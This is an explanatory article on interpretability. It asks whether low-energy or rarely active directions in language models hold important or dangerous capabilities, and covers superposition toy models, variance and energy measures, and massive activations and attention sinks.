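# Do rarely activated directions in language models hold disproportionately important or dangerous capabilities?

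## What "rarely activated", "low-energy" and "important" mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers who study these internal computations usually treat each list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They look for directions in that space that represent something, such as French text, a city's name, or a request the model should refuse. Some directions are active on almost every token, and others on perhaps one in a million.

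Whether quiet directions are disproportionately important depends on what "quiet" and "important" mean. "Quiet" has at least three meanings and "important" has more, and a direction can fit one meaning of either word without fitting the others. One might naturally suspect that quiet directions matter more than their size suggests, and that they hold knowledge a developer would rather a model lacked, such as how to culture a pathogen. This suspicion has practical relevance because some methods for editing a model protect the directions with the most energy and leave the rest open to change.

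### Activations, directions and features

An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes at one layer for one token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is cheap to experiment on, the vector has 768 entries; in Mistral 7B it has 4,096. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads a running activation vector and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

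new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small network, transforms the information at each token separately. The vector that both update for each token is called the residual stream.

A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space. An activation's component along a direction is the number we get by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Individual entries have no special role in the residual stream's arithmetic, so a meaningful direction can point anywhere and will typically mix many entries.

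A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Most work in the field assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction and that the component along it measures how strongly the feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that works in some settings: probes and steering experiments support it for many concepts, while other concepts turn out to have nonlinear representations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the usual formula,

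h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where h is the activation, each w is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's value on the current token. In the sparse case most of the f's are zero on any given token. The sum can contain more features than the space has dimensions (superposition), and then some of the directions must overlap.

### Three rankings of the same directions

Firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a feature's value is not zero, is the simplest measure of quietness. Computing it requires a list of features and a body of text.

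Variance needs only the text. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of activations, subtracts their average, and asks along which directions the remainder spreads out most. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations and u is a direction, then

variance along u = uᵀCu

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis* that the unit vector that maximizes this quantity is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, which equals the variance along that vector. Each later component has the most variance among directions at right angles to all earlier ones, and the last, with the least variance, are the minor components. A component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

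In trained language models, a single component can hold most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the top component holds about 93% of the variance after layers 3 to 5, compared with 4 to 5% in untrained copies. The top component's share is 64% after the last layer and 6% after the final normalisation, a rescaling step just before the output.

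The choice of text matters as much, because the dataset defines PCA's axes, as Jolliffe and Cadima stress. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) studies "truth directions", which separate a model's activations for true statements from those for false ones. Whether the truth direction had low variance depended on the prompts. On three of seven tasks it accounted for between 0.5% and 1% of the variance, while the largest-variance direction at right angles to it accounted for 28 to 36%. On another task the truth direction accounted for 29% and the largest one at right angles to it for 18%.

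The last ranking concerns the weights, the fixed numbers that a model learns in training, and requires no text at all. Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors a weight matrix W as

W = USVᵀ

The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and S holds one non-negative singular value for each pair. The matrix takes the component of its input along a column of V, multiplies it by the paired singular value, and writes the result along the matching column of U. A small singular value means that the matrix produces little output per unit of input along that direction.

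A direction's contribution to the output depends on the size of the activations along it as well as on its singular value. Suppose activations have a mean squared component of 400 along a direction with singular value 0.1, and 0.01 along a direction with singular value 2. The first direction contributes 0.1² × 400 = 4 to the mean square of the output and the second contributes 2² × 0.01 = 0.04, so ranking them by singular value alone would reverse their order.

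*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared each input singular vector of a weight matrix with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance and recorded the best match. In one MLP matrix of BERT, an early transformer, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for the directions with the largest and smallest singular values, and was lower in between. An attention matrix in Pythia showed almost no overlap anywhere. So a matrix's directions with the smallest singular values can be tuned to the data. But because the test takes the best match over all eigenvectors, a high overlap doesn't show whether the activations vary much or little along the matched eigenvector.

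### Energy, with a worked example

The energy of a feature is the average of its squared value over all tokens. If the feature fires with probability p, always at size a, then it contributes a² on a fraction p of tokens and zero on the others, and

energy = p × a²

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives the case a = 1 from reconstruction error. Leaving a feature of size 1 out of a reconstruction increases the expected squared error by p, so methods that minimise average squared error tend to leave out rare features.

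Take a feature that fires on half of all tokens at size 1, and another that fires on one token in a million at size 20. The energies are 0.5 and 0.0004, a ratio of 1,250. Yet on the token where the rare feature does fire, its squared size is 400, which is 400 times that of the common one. Add a faint feature that is always on:

| Feature | Share of tokens | Size when active | Energy | Variance after centring |
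|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | one half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rare and strong | one millionth | 20 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Constant and faint | all | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The rare feature and the constant one have the same energy, although one is rarely active and the other always is. Subtracting the average, as PCA does, leaves an on-off feature with variance p(1 − p)a², where p is the fraction of the time it is active and a is its size when active. This barely changes the rare feature's energy, halves the common one's and reduces the constant one's to zero.

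The energy along a direction also includes contributions from other features whose directions overlap with it. If the common feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the rare feature's, the common feature contributes 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 along the rare direction, more than twelve times the rare feature's own 0.0004. Variance measured along that direction would mostly come from the common feature. A rare feature can therefore lie along a direction with a fair amount of variance, and a minor component found by PCA need not correspond to any rare feature.

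How closely frequency and energy agree depends on how much firing sizes vary. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations in which each feature has its own firing probability and typical size. The base probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4, an 800-fold difference, while mean sizes range only from 4 to 5, about a 1.6-fold difference after squaring. This design makes frequency determine nearly the whole energy ranking, which need not be true in a trained model.

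### Importance on average and importance when active

The causal importance of a direction is how much the model's output changes when somebody removes or alters it. Variance is a poor guide to this. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the eight highest-variance directions in the middle blocks of GPT-2, which hold about 95% of the variance, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. Salfati suggests the formula importance = variance × sensitivity, where sensitivity is the response to a nudge of fixed size. But Salfati also found sensitivity to be roughly equal in all directions, which would make importance proportional to variance and contradict the perplexity result. This is probably because the nudges were tiny, 1% of the activation's length, and so are weak evidence about the effect of deleting hundreds of directions at once.

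*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) provides similar evidence. It finds that in instruction-tuned models, the direction that decides the next token is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, and the angle is still about 73 to 82 degrees at the final layer. Two random directions in such a high-dimensional space would also be nearly perpendicular, so this is evidence against a special link between variance and prediction, but little more.

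A rare feature's importance score also depends on which tokens it is measured on. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) scores a feature by averaging |∂L/∂f × f| over text, where f is the feature's value and ∂L/∂f is the slope of the output change L with respect to that value. This estimates the effect of switching the feature off, and tokens where the feature is inactive contribute zero. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) studies a score taken at a single token where the feature fires. This score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the feature's contribution at that token is subtracted.

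Call these average importance and conditional importance. For any one measure of effect they obey a simple relation,

average importance = p × (mean effect when active)

Suppose that removing the rare feature from the table shifts the output by 2 units whenever it is active, and removing the common one shifts it by 0.001. The average shift, counting the times when the feature is inactive, is 0.000002 for the rare feature and 0.0005 for the common one. The rare feature is therefore 2,000 times more important when active but 250 times less important on average. People who disagree about whether rare features "matter" may be using different measures of importance.

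Average scores can also miss rare features. Sarkar and Deka used 200 prompts of up to 512 tokens each, at most 102,400 tokens in total, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens had about a one in ten chance of appearing at all. About three quarters of the 1,048,576 features in their largest dictionary for Gemma-2-2B fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, if at all.

Conditional scores avoid this but depend on the token at which they are measured. Researchers usually measure a feature at the token where it fires most strongly, but Noël shows that this token changes with the dictionary used to extract the features. Between any two of six closely related dictionaries, only 13.9% of the features had the same top token. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) also found that how strongly a feature activates does not reliably indicate its influence on the output.

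### Loss on text and harm in the world

All of these measures concern predictions. Training loss is the average error in predicting the next token. It would change a lot if a model lost track of commas but almost not at all if the model forgot every step of a dangerous laboratory protocol, because ordinary text hardly ever contains such protocols. Even conditional importance is only a proxy for harm. Swapping one synonym for another can produce a large KL divergence with no practical consequence, while a consequential change, such as correcting a wrong temperature, may involve only one token. Harm depends on who is asking, what else they know and what they do next. An experiment that aims to measure harm has to test the dangerous ability directly, with questions or tasks, rather than infer it from loss.

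### Three claims inside one question

With these distinctions the title question splits into three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

**Low-energy directions carry real information.** The opposing view is that they hold noise, which a developer could remove without harming the model. Removal experiments can settle this if they show that the model uses the information. Shi and colleagues distinguish between features whose value a decoder can read in the activation and features that, when altered, change behaviour through the expected route, and only the second kind shows that the model uses the information.

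**Low-energy directions carry more than their share per unit of energy.** This claim is about importance divided by energy. For a feature with frequency p, size a and mean effect c when active, the ratio is (p × c) / (p × a²) = c / a². The frequency cancels, so rarity by itself doesn't change the ratio. The rare feature in the table, at size 20, would need 400 times the common feature's effect when active to match its ratio.

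The result also depends on the measure used. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so dividing it by a² treats faint and strong features alike. Dividing by a² automatically favours faint features if the score grows only in proportion to the change, as Sarkar and Deka's does. Noël found that whether one divides by the size of the intervention can reverse a comparison on the same data.

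The claim is easy to satisfy for whole directions. Where one component of Pythia-160M holds 93% of the variance, the others together hold 7%, so they are disproportionately important if they account for even a tenth of what the model does. This would apply to grammar and geography as much as to dangerous capabilities.

**Low-energy directions are richer in dangerous or safety-relevant content than in comparable benign content.** This version of the claim would make low-energy directions a special safety concern, and testing it requires a control. If knowledge of a nerve agent sits in minor components, the next step is to check where the model keeps equally obscure facts about beetles or medieval coinage, matched for frequency and activation strength. If both sit in the same place, the finding is about obscurity rather than danger. A method that ignores low-energy directions could still miss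 the nerve agent, but it would miss the matched benign facts just as often.

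## How networks allot space to rare features

A layer with a few thousand dimensions can't give every feature of language a direction at right angles to all the others. Training either omits some features or lets their directions overlap, and the features that rarely fire seem the obvious ones to omit. Most of what researchers know about this comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data. In these models, researchers choose the features and how often each one fires.

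### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the toy model that most later work adapts. It has n features, and each feature's value is zero on most inputs and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list of values f into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and the transposed matrix Wᵀ reads them back out:

h = Wf

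f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants, called biases, that training can adjust. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Its length ends up near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises the average of

L = I₁(f₁ − f′₁)² + I₂(f₂ − f′₂)² + …

where each I is the importance of one feature, a number that the researcher sets in advance.

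Without the ReLU, the network's best solution resembles PCA: it stores the m most important features at right angles and ignores the rest. The ReLU makes it worthwhile for features to share dimensions. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension. When only the first fires, the reading for the second is negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. The network makes an error only when both fire at once and cancel. Shi and colleagues calculate the average error for two equally important on-off features that fire independently, each with probability p. It is p if the network stores one feature and drops the other, and 2p² if it stores both in opposite directions. At p = 0.01, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

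Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five features fired all the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was zero on 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

### Three outcomes for an extra feature

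When a layer runs out of dimensions, the network can drop an extra feature, give it its own dimension by displacing another feature, or have it share a dimension with other features. Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes in a phase diagram, named after the charts physicists use to show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes an experiment with networks that had one dimension in which to represent two features. The first feature had an importance of 1, the second had an importance between 0.1 and 10, and each fired on between 1% and 100% of inputs. The experiment trained ten networks for each combination of importance and frequency. The networks kept only the more important feature when both fired often, but stored the two in opposite directions when both fired rarely. The change from one outcome to the other was sudden.

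For on-off features we can calculate where the boundaries should lie. Let both fire with probability p, and let the extra feature have importance r. Dropping the extra feature costs pr, dropping the first costs p, and sharing costs p²(1 + r). Sharing is therefore cheapest when

p < (the smaller of 1 and r) / (1 + r)

Two equally important features should share a dimension if they fire on fewer than half of inputs. If one is ten times as important as the other, they should share only if they fire on fewer than 1/11 of inputs, or about 9%.

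Shi and colleagues point out that the diagram shows the solutions that training happened to reach, and that the accompanying theory compares only a few candidate solutions. A comment by Tom McGrath, published with the original paper, adds another regime for networks without biases, in which two important features that fire often can end up pointing the same way, so the network confuses them. For rare features, the most important limitation is that the frequency axis changes both features together, so the diagram doesn't show a rare feature competing with a common one.

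### Frequency times importance

For that case we need the gain from storing a feature. Leaving out a feature that fires with probability p at size a adds its energy, p × a², to the average squared error, and the toy model's loss multiplies this by the feature's importance. Storing the feature perfectly would save all of it, so

gain from storing a feature = p × a² × I

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a slightly more exact version, in which the network outputs a dropped feature's average value instead of zero. This lowers the gain by at most a fraction p, which is negligible for rare features. The same reasoning applies to a language model, even though it predicts tokens and has no list of features to reconstruct. The gain is p times the average reduction in prediction error on the tokens where the feature is active.

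Now take a feature that fires on 1 in 1,000 inputs and has importance 10, and another that fires on 1 in 10 and has importance 1. Both have size 1. The gains are 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 for the rare feature and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the common one. If only one of them could have a dimension, the common one should get it, and the rare feature would need an importance of 100 to draw level. But they can also share:

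| What the one dimension stores | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rare feature only | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| Common feature only | 0.001 × 10 | 0.01 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 0.1 × 0.001 × (1 + 10) | 0.0011 |

Sharing wins easily, even though the rare feature is worth only a tenth as much as the common one. In fact the rare feature's frequency hardly affects whether it should join. Write p₁ and I₁ for the common feature and p₂ and I₂ for the rare one. Adding the rare feature gains p₂I₂ and costs p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂). Both contain p₂, which cancels, and the condition for sharing becomes

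p₁ < I₂ / (I₁ + I₂)

A feature that fires once in a million inputs brings the network little benefit, but it also very rarely fires at the same time as the feature that shares its space. Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often that other feature fires.

This cancellation relies on the ReLU removing all interference when only one of the features fires. The ReLU can't do this once many features share each dimension, because some of them must then overlap positively. When one of those fires, the outputs for the features it overlaps with rise slightly above zero. A rare feature is inactive on nearly every input, so it picks up this noise almost all the time and helps only occasionally. A negative bias can filter out the noise, but it also weakens the signal when the feature does fire.

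Rare features are at a disadvantage in crowded layers. Guo and colleagues trained toy networks with 10,000 features and found that narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest, even when all the features were identical. When frequencies differed moderately, more frequent features were more likely to be stored, and wider networks added the rarest ones last. With equal frequencies, the width needed to store every feature grows roughly as E × log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. If 50 of the 10,000 features are active at a time, the network needs about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Uneven frequencies increase the width required.

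### Importance to the loss is not danger to people

"Importance" in toy models is a weight in the training loss that the researcher chooses. In a language model, a concept's importance depends on how much it helps to predict the training text, not on how much it could harm people.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that frequent or safety-critical features "may require cleaner directions". The theory supports this for frequent features, but it supports it for safety-critical ones only if errors on them raise the training loss a lot, and there is no reason to expect that on ordinary text. A developer could make such errors raise the loss more by adding many training examples where the feature matters, such as dangerous requests followed by refusals. But those examples would make it more useful to recognise a dangerous request, which is a different feature from the dangerous knowledge.

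### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget that training divides among the features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, scaled by its length, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. A dropped feature has 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

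At the minimum of the loss, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. Features that share dimensions must therefore have the same marginal benefit, meaning the reduction in loss from a little more capacity. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this common level when its capacity reaches 1. It gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below this level even at 0. This argument assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss and that every division of the capacity budget can be achieved by some arrangement of directions, but it doesn't depend on the details of the network.

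Scherlis and colleagues studied when features share dimensions, using a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with too few neurons. Whether features share depends on their kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature's value after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1. Features whose weight v exceeds some cut-off c get their own dimension, those below 2c/(k − 1) get none, and those in between share. When k is 3 or less, no features fall in between, so each gets either a full dimension or none.

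Rare features have high kurtosis. If a feature is zero except with probability p, when it is equally likely to be +a or −a, its kurtosis is 1/p. No features share dimensions at p = 1/2, but at p = 0.01 those with weights between about 0.02c and c do, so a feature can matter fifty times less than one with its own dimension and still get some space. However, all features in this model have the same kurtosis and variance. Because the variance is fixed, rarer features must be stronger when they fire, which removes the disadvantage that a rare feature of ordinary strength would have.

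### Whether real models drop rare features

In theory, a network can either drop rare features or store them all. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) call the first case weak superposition. The network stores only the most frequent features, and its loss comes from the ones it leaves out. In the second case, strong superposition, it stores every feature, and its loss comes from the overlap between them. They moved a toy network from one case to the other by changing weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights. With strong decay, the network dropped rare features. When they reversed the setting so that it pulled every direction towards length 1, the network kept all the features.

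Rare features are represented very differently in the two regimes. In the strong regime, up to about m²/2 features, where m is the network's width, had directions nearly at right angles to one another, and these tended to be the frequent features. The rest were also represented, but their directions were slightly shorter and overlapped more. For a width of 768, as in the smallest GPT-2, m²/2 is about 295,000, well above the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

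Liu and colleagues then examined four families of real models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the language-model head, the final matrix, which has one row per token and turns the last activation into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, as in strong superposition. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. So real models seem to keep rare tokens, with overlap.

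I would not extend this to rare concepts without more evidence, and neither do Shi and colleagues, whose survey notes that the analysis didn't measure intermediate layers. The head is designed with a row for every token, but a network won't necessarily have a direction for an obscure fact about chemistry. A substantial row doesn't necessarily hold much information, either. Liu and colleagues suggest that training may give an unimportant token a non-zero row because negative overlaps keep the token's score low where it doesn't belong.

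Some evidence suggests that networks drop features outside the most frequent ones, and some suggests that they keep them. Guo and colleagues cite experiments by Sarkar and Deka with narrow "student" models that learn to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width, the students' loss stopped falling at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines words in a small model of real text with 800 hidden dimensions. A linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words well enough to meet the study's threshold, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. A linear probe, the usual tool for finding a concept in a model, could therefore miss a rare word that the model stores.

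In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested an extreme case of packing by training toy networks with 160 equally important features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was zero on 99% of inputs, and the networks kept all 160. The directions had an average squared length of about 1.40, compared with 1 for a feature with its own dimension, and each overlapped slightly with very many others. Bal reports a capacity of about 0.08 per feature, but the paper's formula omits one factor of squared length. Restoring it gives about 0.11, close to the 20/160 = 0.125 each feature would get if the dimensions were divided equally. In a separate run with 32 features of declining importance and 8 dimensions, the network dropped the 10 least important. All the features within each run were equally rare, so neither result shows how much space a rare feature gets among common ones.

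Bal also found that rare features take longer to learn. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, no feature needs to share a dimension. But when each feature fired on 1% of inputs, about 82% of them appeared to share after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so a model with enough dimensions may still represent it poorly if training is too short.

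Architecture may matter too. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) repeated the toy experiments with this design and did not find the sudden changes in the phase diagram. For the same total number of parameters, ordinary networks stored more features, while the mixtures stayed closer to one feature per dimension. This might mean that mixtures drop more rare features, but the experts had only one to five dimensions each, and in a transformer the experts share a residual stream, where features can still overlap.

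Counting the features in a trained model doesn't settle how it allots space to rare ones, because the count can depend on how much weight rare features get. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) calculate each sparse autoencoder feature's share of total activation and convert the entropy of these shares into an effective number of features. Suppose 100 common features account for 99% of activation in equal parts, and 10,000 rare ones split the remaining 1% equally. The effective number is then about 111. This is a reasonable measure of how a model uses its space on average, but it would only fall to 100 if the model lost all 10,000 rare features.

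### A rare feature can lie along a busy axis

Even if a model stores a rare feature, the feature's direction needn't have low variance. Let w be its direction, with length 1, and let θ₁, θ₂ and so on be the angles between w and the principal components, whose variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Then

variance along w = λ₁cos²θ₁ + λ₂cos²θ₂ + …

The squared cosines add up to 1, so each is the share of the direction's squared length that lies on one component. A rare feature at 60 degrees to a high-variance axis has a quarter of its squared length on that axis, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 1/2 and its square is 1/4.

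In some layers of Pythia-160M, one component holds about 93% of the variance. A direction at 60 degrees to that component would have at least 0.25 × 93%, or about 23%, of the total variance, even if its feature fired only once in a million tokens. Sixty degrees is an unusually small angle in a space of 768 dimensions. But even a random direction has on average 1/768 of the variance, or 0.13%, while the 767 smaller components average about 0.009% each.

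When features share dimensions, a rare feature can lie even closer to an axis along which activations vary a lot. In the one-dimensional example, the rare feature points directly opposite the common one, so all of its squared length lies on the axis where the common feature varies. Larger networks have some pressure against this, because a feature collides with its neighbours less often when they are rare too. Guo and colleagues found that frequent features get more of the available dimensions and overlap less with other features. Rare features therefore probably tend to lean towards parts of the space where activations vary less, though not always.

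In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) measure this by computing the share of each feature's squared length that lies in each eigenspace of the matrix WWᵀ. An eigenspace is a set of directions that the matrix stretches equally. They prove that in toy models whose features use up all the capacity, each feature falls within a single eigenspace, so a split like the one at 60 degrees wouldn't occur. But WWᵀ ignores how often a feature fires, whereas the covariance matrix weights each feature's direction by the variance of the feature's value. A feature can therefore lie in one eigenspace of WWᵀ and still spread across several principal components.

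The phrase "rarely activated direction" is therefore misleading. The feature is rarely active, but activations can have a non-zero component along its direction on almost every token. Deleting the low-variance components would not necessarily delete the feature either. In the 60-degree example, keeping only the high-variance axis would leave the feature at half its original strength.

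## What the largest activations do

A direction is low-energy only relative to the others, and in most language models a handful of very large activations supply much of the total energy. Experiments suggest that these activations work more like fixed settings than stores of knowledge. They barely change from one input to the next, but many models stop working without them. Their large share of the energy therefore doesn't show that low-energy directions are dispensable.

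### Two kinds of outlier

Engineers ran into these values when they tried to compress models by quantisation, which rounds numbers to a few levels, such as the 256 that 8 bits can represent. The levels have to span the largest value, so a single value of 1,000 among values near 1 makes almost all the others round to zero. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that such outliers made 8-bit models much less accurate. They dealt with this by keeping part of the arithmetic in higher precision (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025, *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*).

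An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large on many tokens. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ranked the absolute values of all coordinates over 50,000 text fragments and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1%. By this test, eight models each had 4 to 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

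A massive activation is a single huge value that appears on only a few tokens, usually the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a full stop. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who named the phenomenon in 2024, required the value to exceed 100 and to be at least 1,000 times the median. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 24 recent models in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, and 20 met both conditions. The largest values ranged from the hundreds in the Qwen3.5 family to about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 7,968 but did not qualify, because the median on the same token was 13.9, a ratio of about 570.

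Untrained models have no massive activations. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked them as the Pythia models were trained. By the end of training, the largest value was 83 times the median in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 times in the one with 1.4 billion and 3,200 times in the one with 12 billion.

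### How a massive activation forms

A different group, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values through the Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the MLP of the second layer. This kind of MLP computes two sets of weighted sums from its input, multiplies them in pairs and adds up the products, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For the few coordinates that spike, one term dominates:

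output ≈ λ(s·x)²

Here x is the input after normalisation, s is a fixed direction, and λ is a large number that depends on the coordinate. Normalisation gives x a length of √4096 = 64. A token whose input has a cosine of 0.5 with s produces an output of 32²λ = 1,024λ, while one with a cosine of 0.05 produces only about 10λ. All the coordinates that spike share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in fixed proportions.

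The first token almost always lines up with s. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns it towards s. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary token in first position, more than 98% spiked in every model. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose starting vectors had hardly changed during training. Similarly, delimiters spike because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

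The residual stream then carries the spike through the middle layers, whose own additions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. One or a few late layers largely cancel it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. Raman and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 8B, where coordinate 788 of the first token receives about −300 early on and about +300 in the last layer.

Chen and colleagues found the sudden jump and long plateau in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but in Gemma and Qwen3.5 the largest values grew more gradually and often peaked late.

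### From spikes to attention sinks

Before each attention or MLP computation, the model rescales the activation to a fixed length:

normalised h = √d × h / |h|

where d is the number of coordinates and |h| is the length of h. Suppose d is 4,096, one coordinate is 2,000 and all the others have size 1. The length is about 2,001, so normalisation multiplies everything by 64/2,001. The spike becomes 64, and the other coordinates shrink to about 0.03. Without the spike they would have stayed at 1.

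Normalisation thus erases most of what distinguishes one spike token from another. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of different spike tokens point in almost the same direction once the spike has formed. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same in Qwen3-4B for the first token of inputs from several tasks.

Attention heads use this constancy. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can attend to, and divides its attention according to how well they match. The shares must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token holds information useful to it. A spike token has nearly the same key in every text, and many heads learn queries that match that key. The spike token therefore becomes an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of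 its meaning.

An attention head copies a third vector, the value, from each token it attends to. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, so attending to a sink changes little. A head can therefore reduce its output by shifting attention to the sink.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested whether the spike causes the attention sink. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the start token and changed nothing else. The start token's activation vector then stayed at most twice as long as those of other tokens. The share of heads that gave the start token at least 30% of their attention on average fell from 85–100% to zero.

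### Zero against the mean

One way to find out whether a value carries information is to replace it with its average. This removes everything that varies with the input but keeps the constant part, whereas setting the value to zero removes both. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, did both in a wide range of models, at the layer where the massive activations first appear. They took the averages from 100 samples of one dataset, separately for first tokens and later ones, and tested on other datasets. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

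| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The model performed as well with the mean as with the original values, so these coordinates carry almost no information about the particular text. The model's handling of a rare word later in the passage can't depend on how the spike varies, though it may depend on the spike being there.

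Models differ greatly in how much they depend on the spike. In GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, setting it to zero changed WikiText perplexity by at most 0.15. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break, though the damage tended to be worse in models where the spike appeared suddenly, stayed flat and vanished suddenly.

Raman and colleagues also replaced the spike with a mean, and perplexity in Llama 2 13B rose from 4.4 to 1.3 million. But they used the mean of the whole array of activations, which removes the constant part of the spike that its own mean would keep, so the result doesn't contradict the table.

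### Whether models need them

A trained model may depend on its spikes only because the rest of its weights developed around them. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. With standard normalisation, the largest activation was 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Adding a second normalisation at the output of each block reduced the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. Normalising queries and keys instead of the whole input reduced it to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. Neither change worsened perplexity, and both models still had attention sinks, which evidently formed by other means.

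Larger spikes didn't help either. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275, while perplexity worsened slightly to 10.4 and fewer heads had sinks.

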